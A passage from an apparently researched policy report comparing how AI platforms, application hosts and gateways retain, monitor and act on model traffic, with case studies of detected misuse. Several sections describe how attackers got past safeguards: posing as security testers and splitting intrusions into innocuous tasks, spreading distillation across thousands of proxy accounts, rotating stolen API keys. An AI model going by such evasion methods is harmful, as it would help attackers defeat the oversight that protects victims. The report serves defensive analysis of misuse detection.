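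The exemption is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's original argument that stored history is essential, because some of the largest users of these models have had none for several months. These customers are well known and unlikely to plan attacks themselves, but they are attractive targets for credential theft, a kind of misuse that Anthropic found difficult to spot without monitoring over time.

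Competition probably made a strict retention rule harder to keep. According to Axios, an Anthropic risk report in August predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt Anthropic's business, especially if competitors didn't follow. The following week, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing, a system it presented as a way to keep offering zero retention.

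OpenAI's system works similarly. The text stays in storage that the customer controls, or on OpenAI's machines, encrypted with keys that only the customer has. Software checks related interactions together and sends the customer the full alert, while OpenAI receives only the alert's category and severity unless the customer chooses to share more. OpenAI can then decide whether to act against an account without reading the conversations, but its staff can't check for themselves whether the alert was a mistake.

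Both systems cast doubt on the assumption behind the June terms that the developer or the platform must hold readable records to look for patterns. Someone still has to store the text, and the software that reads it has to be accurate because fewer people will see its errors.

### How the other platforms compare

Google Cloud's retention periods look contradictory until one separates the models they apply to. Google Cloud has three sets of rules.

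For most of its own models, Google stores only prompts that a classifier has flagged as suspicious, and keeps them for up to 90 days. This applies only to customers on its standard online terms, since those with a negotiated "Master Agreement" are exempt by default. In August, Google Cloud's page also offered a form for requesting an exemption, but the November version no longer includes it.

A second set covers "Google Frontier Models", a category that so far contains only a version of Gemini 4 Argon with looser limits on cybersecurity work. Google may store prompts and responses for up to 30 days inside the customer's environment. Software splits the text into anonymised "shingles", short overlapping fragments that make near-identical requests easy to find, and looks for patterns of use. Customers with a Master Agreement are again exempt from human review.

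Google applies its strictest rules to other companies' "Advanced AI" models, storing all prompts and responses for up to 30 days. The rules cover every version of Claude Fable and Mythos, and OpenAI's GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna. They also cover some recent Claude Opus and Sonnet models when a customer uses them through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program.

Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum* governs this third set of models, and a customer must accept it for each project before enabling one of them. It allows Google to keep the text outside the customer's account, combine data to look for violations, and have authorised staff read the text where necessary. Google must give 30 days' notice before applying the addendum to a generally available feature. A reseller must impose equivalent duties on its own customers and give Google the right to enforce them directly. A project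 can be exempt only if the model's developer approves zero retention for it.

It is less clear whether Anthropic can see text from Google Cloud. Google tells customers of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that they must enable sharing with Anthropic, but Anthropic says in its documentation that the retained data stays in Google's environment. Farris's explanation for Bedrock might apply too, since Google mentions automated tools run by "Google and Model Providers". Google Cloud also sells a version of Claude that Anthropic manages, and Anthropic handles the data for that version itself.

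Microsoft has a similar split. It runs OpenAI's models on Azure, its cloud, as part of a group called Azure Direct Models, and OpenAI receives none of the text. Microsoft's terms don't say how long it keeps samples for human review, though a Microsoft employee gave a figure of up to 30 days in Microsoft Q&A's *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025* (2025). Large managed customers can apply for "modified abuse monitoring", which ends the storage and human review but keeps the automated checks. Microsoft warns that this may make detection less accurate. If the automated checks find severe or repeated abuse, Microsoft may ask the customer to turn human review back on.

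Microsoft sells access to Claude on Azure through Foundry, its platform for AI models, but Anthropic operates the model and handles the data. InfoQ (2026) reported that flagged text can go to Anthropic's reviewers even when the model runs on Azure's machines. One consultant said a large Dutch bank had banned Claude on Foundry over its data arrangements, which at the time also lacked a European processing zone.

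OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs of all use of its own API for up to 30 days by default. The logs can include prompts, responses and classifier results. Approved customers can choose modified abuse monitoring, which keeps their text out of these logs, or zero data retention, which also stops several features from saving conversations. In return, they take responsibility for making sure their users follow OpenAI's rules.

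OpenAI can also withdraw these exemptions for a particular customer and model after written notice. Under "Private Retention", it stores the text in encrypted form and excludes it from human review unless the law requires otherwise. Under "Safety Retention", its staff may read flagged text if reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe harm. Withdrawing exemptions case by case is less intrusive than storing everybody's conversations in advance, but the notice alerts the suspect, and earlier conversations are no longer available.

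Monitoring of OpenAI's closed models therefore depends on which company the customer buys from. Google stores everything, and so does OpenAI by default, while AWS stores flagged traffic and Microsoft stores a sample of suspicious use. A customer who dislikes one company's terms may be able to get a similar model under another's.

The table gives the terms in early December 2026, leaving aside legal duties such as reporting images of child sexual abuse.

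| Platform and models | What it stores | How long | Who may read it | Who may opt out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock: Claude Fable 5, 5.1, 5.2 | All prompts and outputs | Up to 30 days | AWS's software; AWS staff for flagged text | Customers eligible for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, until 31 December 2026 |
| Amazon Bedrock: OpenAI's closed models | Flagged traffic | Up to 30 days | AWS's software | Eligible customers, on request |
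| Amazon Bedrock: Claude Opus 4.8 | Nothing | – | Nobody | No need |
| Google Cloud: "Advanced AI" (Claude Fable and Mythos; GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna) | All prompts and responses | Up to 30 days | Software run by Google and the developer; authorised Google staff | Projects that the developer approves |
| Google Cloud: Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive) | Prompts and responses | Up to 30 days | Google's software; Google staff for flagged prompts, if the customer is on online terms | No general opt-out; Master Agreement customers are exempt from human review |
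| Google Cloud: Google's other models | Flagged prompts | Up to 90 days | Authorised Google staff | Master Agreement customers, exempt by default |
| Microsoft Azure: Azure Direct Models, including OpenAI's | A sample of suspicious prompts and outputs | Up to 30 days, according to a Microsoft employee in 2025 | Authorised Microsoft staff | Managed customers, with approval |
| Microsoft Foundry: Claude Fable | All prompts and outputs | At least 30 days; up to 2 years if flagged | Anthropic's software; approved Anthropic reviewers for flagged text | Customers eligible for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
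| Anthropic's own interface: Claude Fable and Mythos | All prompts and outputs | At least 30 days; up to 2 years if flagged | Anthropic's software; approved Anthropic reviewers for flagged text | Customers eligible for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
| OpenAI's own interface | Logs of all use, which may include prompts and responses | Up to 30 days, or longer if the law or safety requires | OpenAI | Customers that OpenAI approves |

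## What platform monitoring has caught and missed

Most public evidence on how well platforms detect misuse comes from the companies that do the monitoring. Their threat reports describe the people they caught, so the reports can't show how many went undetected. But they often show how much an attacker had done before the company noticed.

The fullest record is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic picked these cases because they were unusual. For a broader analysis, it drew on 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse in the year to March 2026, which it had found through automated checks and staff investigations.

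### A hacking campaign disguised as security testing

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its programming tool, to break into computer networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

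The attackers told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Their software divided each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own, and Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results.

The group's sustained activity, which peaked at several requests a second, eventually triggered detection. Over the next ten days, Anthropic worked out the extent of the campaign, banned accounts as it found them, and notified victims and authorities.

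Anthropic doesn't say when the campaign began, so the delay before detection is unclear. It was long enough for the group to steal data and, Anthropic believes, pass its access to other teams. Banning an account doesn't undo this, because the intruders keep any stolen passwords and hidden access until the victims change the passwords and close off the access.

A weapons group in northern Yemen also got a lasting benefit before its ban. Anthropic blocked many of its requests but not all, and the group used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket. A test firing apparently failed, and the group returned to Claude within hours to find out why. By the time Anthropic banned the accounts, the group had built simulation software that ran without Claude.

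Sometimes the first warning comes from outside the company, as when Anthropic found a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from investigators at the All Eyes on Wagner project. Across these cases, people mostly got past monitoring by hiding the purpose of their work and spreading it over many sessions or accounts.

### Copying a model through thousands of accounts

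Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, is a normal way for a developer to make a smaller version of its own model. It becomes a problem for the platform when a competitor does it secretly. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so Chinese developers have reached it through proxy services, which open many accounts under false identities and relay requests through them.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) disclosed three distillation campaigns in February. Together they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million request-and-answer exchanges.

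A single request revealed very little. Anthropic's example is a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning, which any business might send. The prompt became suspicious when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. In DeepSeek's campaign, accounts also shared payment methods and sent traffic at coordinated times. Anthropic traced the campaigns to particular companies through IP addresses and request metadata. Some of the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot.

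Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. But when Anthropic launched a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

The bans and publicity in February didn't end the practice, as the later figures show.

| Company | Period | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Disclosed February 2026 | Over 150,000 | About 24,000 across the three February campaigns |
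| Moonshot | Disclosed February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | Included in the 24,000 |
| MiniMax | Disclosed February 2026 | Over 13 million | Included in the 24,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 on the busiest day |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one proxy network |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation |
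| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million | Not given |

The counts cover different periods, and better detection may explain some of the increase. The counts also come from a competitor that wants tighter restrictions on these companies. Even so, Anthropic describes Alibaba's campaign as the largest it has measured.

At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day. That averages about 850 for each of the 3,500 accounts, or one every 100 seconds. A business using automated coding tools could easily send as many, so the volume from one account wouldn't necessarily look strange.

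When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly switched to a second pool. Some accounts in the second pool were also relaying requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic tries to identify the organisation behind a group of accounts and act against all of them together, because a proxy service can soon replace a single account.

Through monitoring, Anthropic found the campaign and identified Alibaba as the company behind it, but too late to stop Alibaba from using Claude's answers to help train three versions of its Qwen model.

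Attackers can also respond to stronger safeguards on one model by switching to another. Zhipu tried to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable, then gave up because Anthropic's safeguards were spoiling the results. Its employees switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another US developer's leading model, which they thought had weaker protection.

A developer can obtain Claude's answers without sending a request. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, which got them from intermediaries that recorded their users' conversations. SenseTime also used Claude directly to write its distillation software and to run and monitor training, but the purchased conversations came from other people's accounts.

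### Stolen keys and resold access

Criminals can also use somebody else's account instead of opening their own. An API key is a string of characters that a customer's software sends with each request to identify the account. Anyone who copies the key can use the model at the customer's expense.

In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that people were using its customers' keys to generate forbidden content, according to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*. It investigated and found that the group had collected the keys from public websites. Microsoft sued ten unidentified people that December.

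Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) calls the group Storm-2139 and divides it into three roles. Creators wrote the tools, providers adapted them and sold access, and users made the images, many of them sexual images of celebrities who hadn't consented. A court allowed Microsoft to seize a website important to the operation. The lawsuit helped Microsoft learn more about the group. In February 2025, Microsoft named four defendants, from Iran, the UK, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said it was also preparing criminal referrals.

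Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that the group produced thousands of harmful images despite Microsoft's filters and abuse monitoring, and that the defendants' software copied images from Azure to a computer at AWS. Microsoft ran the model and could examine the requests, but AWS, as the infrastructure provider, would have had little reason to notice a rented machine relaying traffic.

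A thief with a stolen key looks like the paying customer to the platform. The thief's requests appear in the customer's logs and on the customer's bill, and any warning goes to the customer's email address. *Microsoft Takes Legal Action Against AI “Hacking as a Service” Scheme* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a description of how the scheme's software made its requests resemble legitimate ones. Microsoft's customer agreement also makes the customer responsible for any use of the service that breaks the terms.

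Suppose our laboratory firm leaves its key in a phone app and a thief extracts it. The thief's dangerous questions about viruses now reach the platform through the account of a firm whose users ask about viruses every day. If the platform closes the account, the firm's chatbot stops working and the thief moves on to another stolen key. Cancelling only the key is less disruptive but may not be enough. Anthropic found malware that stayed on victims' computers and copied each new login after the old one stopped working.

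Stolen keys can keep working for weeks. In spring 2026, a French-speaking hacker with political motives spent a month attacking European political parties, media and think-tanks using only stolen keys. The hacker's software rotated among the keys so that its requests blended in with the owners' requests. The hacker got into at least 14 of 42 targets and copied about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. Anthropic disrupted the campaign but doesn't say what first exposed it. In another case, criminals used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

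There is now a market for this access. Thieves sell keys to brokers, who often supply fraudulent resellers, and the resellers replace each key when its allowance runs out. Buyers can also be victims. One group advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model and stole their Anthropic logins.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported in November 2026 that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. The agency linked the attackers' lower costs to widely available hacking software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*).

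Platforms can act against the resellers, because the stolen requests still reach the platforms' systems, but not against an attacker who runs an open-weight model on rented machines, as on route (c) or (d) for our chatbot. Better monitoring may therefore encourage some attackers to switch to open-weight models, especially as these improve.

The targets can still defend themselves. The NCSC said the attacks exploited no new kinds of weakness and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The hacking tools also generate a lot of network activity, which helps victims detect them, although future tools may generate less.

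### Why most alarms are false

Rare misuse creates the same difficulty as rare secret training: even an accurate classifier will produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a platform handles 100 million conversations a day, of which 100 are malicious. Its classifier catches 95% of the malicious conversations and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the harmless ones:

true flags = 100 × 0.95 = 95

false flags = 99,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 100,000

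Only about one flag in 1,050 is real. At five minutes per flag, checking one day's flags would take more than 1,000 people working eight-hour shifts. For half the flags to be real, the platform would have to cut its false-positive rate to about one in a million without catching fewer attackers.

Grouping the flags by account can help a lot. Suppose the 100 million conversations come from a million accounts with 100 conversations each, and the malicious ones come from ten accounts with ten malicious conversations each. Suppose also that the platform reviews only accounts that receive at least four flags in a day.

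An honest account will usually have none. If false flags occur independently, the chance of four or more is roughly the number of ways to choose four conversations from 100, multiplied by the chance that the classifier wrongly flags all four:

3.9 million × 0.001^4 ≈ 4 in a million

Among a million accounts, about four honest ones would reach the limit. The ten malicious accounts would almost certainly reach it too, since the classifier catches 95% of their malicious conversations. Reviewers would then check about 14 accounts, ten of them malicious.

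Real false alarms are less evenly spread. A company that tests computer security will ask about break-ins every day, and a virology laboratory will ask about viruses. Suppose 1,000 of the honest accounts do such work and the classifier wrongly flags 5% of their conversations. About 740 of them would reach four flags on a given day. The list would contain roughly 750 accounts, ten of them malicious. That is still manageable, but suspending everyone on the list would cut off hundreds of legitimate researchers.

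Attackers can also evade the rule by spreading their conversations across more accounts. If the 100 malicious conversations came from 100 different accounts, each account would normally receive one flag at most, and the rule would miss them all. To catch them, the platform would first have to link the accounts through something they had in common, such as a payment method or the timing of their requests. Anthropic's investigations of distillation relied on such links.

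Grouping would still find the misuse if someone stole the laboratory firm's key, because ten malicious conversations under that key would put the firm's account on the list. The reviewers would then have to work out that the firm was the victim, which is harder if the platform keeps no history of the firm's normal use.

### Controls against a hostile state

Ansari's assessment of twenty controls on running models helps explain which of these failures better monitoring could fix. Ansari sorted them into six controls for monitoring, seven for verifying that the monitoring is truthful, and seven for enforcement. All seven enforcement controls and four from each of the other groups rely on technology already in commercial use. These fifteen include identifying account holders, filtering outputs and limiting how many requests a customer can send.

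A control in commercial use may still fail to satisfy a regulator or withstand an attack. Ansari assessed this against four kinds of adversary, each at three levels of ability: the developer, the deployer that puts the model into service, the end user, and someone who fine-tunes the model or builds on it. Output filtering was adequate in two of the twelve combinations, partly effective in five and inadequate in five.

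None of the twenty controls was adequate against a deployer with the abilities of a state. Such a deployer runs the model itself, so it can switch off the filters and falsify the logs. GTG-1002 also had state backing, but it used Anthropic's service, so Anthropic could examine its requests and ban it.

In one of Anthropic's later cases, a researcher with links to Chinese military institutions used Claude to build software for attacking air defences, and connected the software to another model on an internal network. Anthropic could ban the accounts on its own service, but it had no control over the other model.

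Ansari's ratings are a useful overview of the options, but they are one author's judgement. A second person independently rated seven of the twenty controls for readiness, agreed exactly with Ansari on five, and rated the other two one step more cautiously. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of agreement, was 0.74 with partial credit for near misses and 0.53 without it (1 is perfect agreement). With only seven controls, neither figure is very precise. Ansari based the readiness ratings mainly on published research and companies' documentation, so they don't measure how often the controls catch real attackers.

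### Sharing warnings between companies

An attacker can use several platforms, so one company may hold the evidence that another needs. The proxy services behind the February campaigns spread their accounts across Anthropic's interface and other companies' clouds. Anthropic shared technical signs of the campaigns with other AI developers, cloud providers and authorities. In some cases, other companies had seen the same people on their platforms, which helped Anthropic confirm who was responsible.

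The operators of a network of fraudulent dating apps used Claude for conversations with victims and other developers' models for different tasks. Anthropic passed its findings to those developers, who might otherwise have seen only their part of the fraud.

Much of what Anthropic publishes consists of "indicators", such as IP addresses, website names and the names of malicious programs. Other platforms can search their own records for these without reading the original conversations. However, indicators go out of date when an attacker changes servers, and they can implicate innocent people. For example, if a platform shares the name of an account whose key was stolen, other platforms might refuse service to the account's owner.

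The law also makes it easier to share technical signs than conversations. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally prohibits companies that carry or store communications for the public from disclosing the contents of those communications. The act makes exceptions, including one for protecting the company's own service, and gives companies more freedom to share account records with other businesses. How it applies to AI chatbots remains unsettled.

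In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation covers names, email addresses and often IP addresses. A company needs a legal basis for giving these to a competitor. Preventing fraud can provide one, but the company should share only what that purpose requires.

Under competition law, rival companies can usually warn one another about an attack, but they take a greater legal risk if they agree on which customers to refuse. Each platform is therefore safer if it checks a warning against its own records and makes its own decision, although this gives the attacker more time to move.

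## What application hosts and resellers can see and stop

A model-serving platform can read a question, but it usually doesn't know who asked it or what they did with the answer. The application host deals directly with the user, so it is the company most likely to know both. But many hosts are too small to use this knowledge well, and some built their product to cause harm.

### What the host knows and can do

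Our laboratory firm has an account for each user, which may include a name, work email address and payment card. Some hosts also know a user's age, which matters more for a homework helper than for a laboratory tool. The firm can keep months of conversations even if the platform stores nothing.

An application host also knows what its product is for. A question about how a virus spreads is normal from a vaccine institute but odd from a customer who bought the chatbot to book equipment. The platform receives the same question with much less context.

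Suppose the chatbot is also an agent, meaning it can act through other software, and one of its tools orders laboratory supplies. The platform sees the model's request for an order, but the firm's software places the order, so the firm learns whether the supplier accepted it and where the parcel went.

The firm can ban one user without disturbing the others. It can narrow the chatbot's standing instructions or remove its ordering tool. It can also cap the value of each order and require an employee to approve orders for hazardous materials. Limits on tools and orders are stronger than instructions because they still hold when somebody tricks the model. The firm can also report the user to the platform, which may have seen similar requests elsewhere.

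A firm with five employees probably has nobody to read alerts at night. Free software can help a little. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) describes one such tool for detecting, reviewing and reporting images of child sexual abuse, which now works with a classifier from OpenAI. However, OpenAI approves only organisations that can review what the classifier flags, so a firm still needs someone to do the reviewing.

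Incentives are a harder problem because the host pays for the checks and loses a paying customer with every ban, while the victims are usually strangers to the host. The main pressure on an honest host to stop misuse is the risk of losing access to the model.

### One key, thousands of users

A host often sends all its users' questions to the platform under a single API key, so misuse by some users can lead the platform to cut off the host. OpenAI's *Safety checks* explains that if a customer's requests repeatedly reach a high level of risk, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, OpenAI cuts off the whole organisation's access to the model.

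Suppose our firm has 5,000 users who each ask ten questions a day, and the platform's classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless questions. The firm's key will get about 500 false flags a day, and one user's ten dangerous questions will be hard to find among them. If the platform could separate the users, the average honest user would have one false flag every ten days. A user with ten flags in a day would stand out, though that user might be a virologist asking legitimate questions.

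Per-user identifiers make this separation possible. The host gives each user a fixed code, such as "user_123456", attaches it to each of their requests, and keeps the list showing whose code it is. The platform can then connect one person's requests without learning their name. OpenAI can delay that user's answers while it runs more checks, or block the identifier. It applies these restrictions to suspicious biology and chemistry requests, among other things, so they would suit our firm. It can also restrict a single identifier when the customer has zero data retention.

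Using identifiers also avoids a difficulty that Ansari raises about know-your-customer checks. Such checks suit a few large customers renting machines for training, but a running model receives huge numbers of small requests, many from software. The host can check its own users, and the platform only has to recognise their identifiers.

OpenAI recommends user identifiers but doesn't require them. It suggests making them by hashing each user's email address or internal user number. A random code is safer than a hashed email address, because anyone with a list of addresses can hash them all and look for a match.

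Blocking a code also depends on the host's cooperation. OpenAI asks hosts to stop blocked users from opening new accounts, since a new account would normally come with a new code. OpenAI can't currently unblock a code, so a host might have to issue a new one to a researcher who was blocked by mistake. A dishonest host could also issue a new code to an attacker, or invent a new user for every question.

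Platforms can ask a host for more information when they are suspicious, but a host that misuses the model can lie. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* require customers to cooperate with reasonable requests, including requests to verify who they are and how they use the service. The terms for Anthropic's models in AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* contain the same clause.

### Sites that make fake nude images

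"Nudify" sites turn a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude, usually without that person's consent. They are a good test of the application layer because the host knows what its users are doing and makes money from it.

Most "nudify" sites do little to protect anyone. When the Dutch organisation Offlimits (2025) tested such sites with AI-generated photos, most accepted pictures of minors. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026) found 163 sites accessible from the UK, only two of which verified that users were adults. Another 61 just asked users to click "yes".

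These sites rely on ordinary internet companies. In 2025 the publication Indicator reviewed 85 of them, with Lakatos as lead researcher. *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* reports signs in the code of 62 sites that they used Amazon or Cloudflare for hosting or content delivery. Content delivery means keeping copies of a site's files near its visitors so that pages load quickly. On 53 sites, users could sign in with a Google account. Some sites also took card payments through companies such as PayPal and Coinbase, either directly or through an intermediary.

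These figures describe the websites and don't show where the image models ran. According to the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, nudify tools typically use open-weight models such as Stable Diffusion, so there may be no model developer or model-serving platform to close the account. In that case, the companies that could still act are those that provide hosting, sign-in, payments and advertising. The institute found no sign that the infrastructure and payment companies knew what these customers were doing, which is consistent with how little hosting companies normally check.

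Pressure on nudify sites increased in 2025. In May, the US Take It Down Act made it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-made ones, and gave online platforms a year to start removing them within 48 hours of a victim's request. The act does not restrict the tools used to make the images. In June, Meta sued the company behind one nudify app for advertising on Meta's services.

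The sites survived, and ten of the leading ones had more than 10 million visits in October 2025, 4% more than six months earlier, according to Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year*. Visits to the main address of Clothoff, a well-known site, had more than doubled from their earlier monthly average. Five of the ten sites used Cloudflare, and six still offered Google sign-in. Meta had run at least 9,156 advertisements for such tools since 10 September, despite its lawsuit.

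The institute's count in March 2026 was larger, with 181 sites receiving about 40 million unique visitors a month. Cloudflare served 104 of them, and another 28 used Vercel, a company that hosts websites, so mainstream companies were still serving many of these sites. The two studies chose their sites differently, so the difference between their totals doesn't measure growth.

Because of this concentration, a few companies could disrupt much of the market, but probably not for long. The institute examined 28 sites closely and found at least 12 groups of sites that appeared to share an operator. An operator that loses one of several sites can send visitors to another. Many also use software that lets them move quickly to a new provider. Payments are also hard to stop, since some sites display a familiar card checkout but settle the payment in cryptocurrency.

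App stores had a mixed record, removing some nudify apps from search results but evidently not keeping others out. The institute easily found nudify apps in Apple's and Google's stores in March 2026, but the same searches no longer found them in June. In July, San Francisco's city attorney sent both companies cease-and-desist letters about 13 apps, according to Tate's *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action* (2026). TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting* (2026) counted eight in Apple's store and five in Google's. By December, a WIRED investigation had found a network of more than 400 apps capable of making nudified images, according to the campaigner Sherman (2026) in *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps*.

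Pressure had a clearer effect on Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. Users had been replying to women's photos and asking Grok to undress them. After a public outcry in January 2026, Grok's developer, xAI, limited image editing to paying users and then added safeguards. The institute found that people kept asking, in more than 15,000 posts in March, but that Grok appeared to have stopped complying. A company with a general-purpose product can block one harmful use and keep the rest of its business, but a nudify site has little else to sell.

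xAI nevertheless sued to block a Minnesota law against nudification technology. Techdirt's *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit* (2026) disliked the company but supported its free-speech challenge, calling the law very badly drafted. A federal judge refused to block the law, according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*, because the state's interest in protecting the public weighed heavily in its favour.

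The European Union's ban on nudify apps took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers apps that lack adequate safeguards against making sexual images without consent, with fines of up to €35 million. Bot Mutiny's *EU Nudifier App Ban Takes Effect* (2026) relays WIRED's report of an audit of the ten most popular sites. Nine were still accessible from at least two EU countries. Eight removed clothing from a test image, and their only safeguard was a box users ticked to confirm they had consent. A few days is too short to judge the ban, but most operators hadn't closed their sites before it took effect.

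### What the EU AI Act asks of deployers

The ban is part of the EU's AI Act, which also puts duties on "deployers". The act uses this word more narrowly than usual, to mean a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. Our firm sells a chatbot under its own name, so it would probably count as the system's "provider", while the laboratories that use the chatbot would be deployers.

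Most of the deployer duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. A deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor how it works. It must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months if it controls them. If it has reason to think the system poses a serious risk, it must stop using the system and inform the provider and the authorities. Amendments adopted in 2026 postponed these duties for most high-risk systems until December 2027.

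These duties resemble some of the controls that an application host has. Six months is also much longer than the 30 days that many platforms keep text, although a system's logs needn't contain whole conversations. But the duties mainly protect people from a badly designed or carelessly used system. They don't require a host to verify its users' identities, ban those who misuse the product or pass identifiers to the platform. A chatbot that plans laboratory work would probably not count as high-risk, even though a user could do great harm with it.

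### Gateways and compute resellers

A model gateway gives customers access to many companies' models through one account and interface. Gateways are lawful, unlike the trade in stolen keys or the dealers described in *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* who use accounts opened with stolen cards. But a gateway also adds a company between the user and the model.

Gateways differ in what they record. The gateway OpenRouter always keeps metadata, such as the length of each prompt and answer. It stores the text if the customer agrees or if it suspects child sexual abuse material. Some model providers also require text to be kept to prevent abuse, so OpenRouter or the provider may keep it. Cloudflare's *Log AI Gateway request metadata without storing payloads* (2026) explains that its gateway stores prompts and answers by default, but customers can choose to keep only metadata.

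Upstream providers can impose some of their rules on a gateway's customers. Since 18 October 2026, Google has required the right to keep flagged prompts for up to 90 days when OpenRouter sends requests to Google's models on Vertex. Customers who refuse can't use those models through OpenRouter's standard connection. OpenRouter has also announced that it will screen every request for child sexual abuse material, including requests under zero data retention.

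OpenRouter's *Enterprise Access Agreement* makes the customer solely responsible for breaking a model's terms, and the customer can lose access to the model without notice. The customer may not resell the service but can build it into a product for its own customers. Our firm could therefore use OpenRouter for its chatbot without giving OpenRouter a list of users.

User identifiers can restore some of the missing information. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* explains that its gateway forwards a host's user identifiers to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on other companies' clouds. OpenRouter's *User Tracking* describes a similar system that mixes the identifier into a hashed identity before sending it on. If a host supplies no identifiers, all its users share one identity, so a block on one user can affect them all.

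The table shows what would remain if our firm used a gateway to reach a platform that rents its machines from somebody else.

| Company | What it knows about the user | What it can cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory firm | Account details, full conversations and orders | The user |
| Gateway | The firm's account, the text passing through and a user code if the firm sends one | The firm |
| Model-serving platform | The gateway's account, the text and at most a hashed identity | That identity, or the gateway's access |
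| Infrastructure provider | The platform's account and its use of the machines | The platform's machines |

Customers can also lose track of the chain. Between July and November 2026, researchers at the security company Dragos sent AI services about two million prompts containing fake passwords and keys that existed nowhere else. If someone tried to use one, the researchers could tell which prompt had leaked. Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, reported that three companies that run models had been broken into and that some services ignored zero-retention settings. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, none of the three companies knew about the break-in until Dragos told them. Intermediaries had also read prompts and passed some to companies that should never have received them.

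OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) announced that the company had dropped three providers and removed 125 endpoints (points of access to particular models) from its zero-retention list, some as a precaution. The findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself, but the company is now checking network connections for providers that forward requests to third parties. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) notes that OpenRouter still hadn't named the three providers by 1 December. The reliability of a gateway's promise about who reads a prompt therefore depends on how much the gateway knows about the companies behind it.

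Compute resellers cause a similar loss of information for infrastructure providers. Suppose a reseller rents 1,000 AI chips and provides eight to each of its 125 customers. The provider sees only one large customer, and unless the reseller shares its records, the provider can't tell which of the 125 is running the laboratory chatbot. If the provider closes the reseller's account, it shuts down all 125 customers.

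The provider's estimate of compute use would also be misleading. If the chips can perform 10^15 operations a second and run at 40% utilisation, the reseller's account would reach about 1.3 × 10^25 operations in a year. That is above the EU's threshold for a model with systemic risk, even though each customer would have used only about 10^23.

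## Controls on dangerous fine-tuning

Training teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, and further training can undo this. Whether a company can prevent that depends largely on who holds the weights and the training examples. A model-serving platform holds both, while the customer controls both on rented machines. A public repository usually receives the finished weights without the examples.

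### Fine-tuning on a platform

Suppose the laboratory firm wants its chatbot to write protocols in the firm's own style. It uploads a few hundred sample questions with ideal answers, and the platform trains a private version of the model on them. The firm gets a name for the new model, but usually not a copy of its weights. The firm sends requests using that name, and the platform can monitor them like any others.

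The platform can vet the customer, screen the training examples, test the fine-tuned model, keep the weights on its own machines and monitor how people use the model afterwards.

Companies publish little about how they vet customers. Thinking Machines, an AI company, runs Tinker, a service that lets customers use their own training methods on models the company hosts. Its paper *A Safe Path to Open Weights* proposes giving vetted defenders, such as people who find and fix software flaws, access to fine-tuning as one stage before a model's full release. The company's *Service Terms of Use* (2026) require ordinary customers to provide accurate account and payment details, which is much weaker than an identity check.

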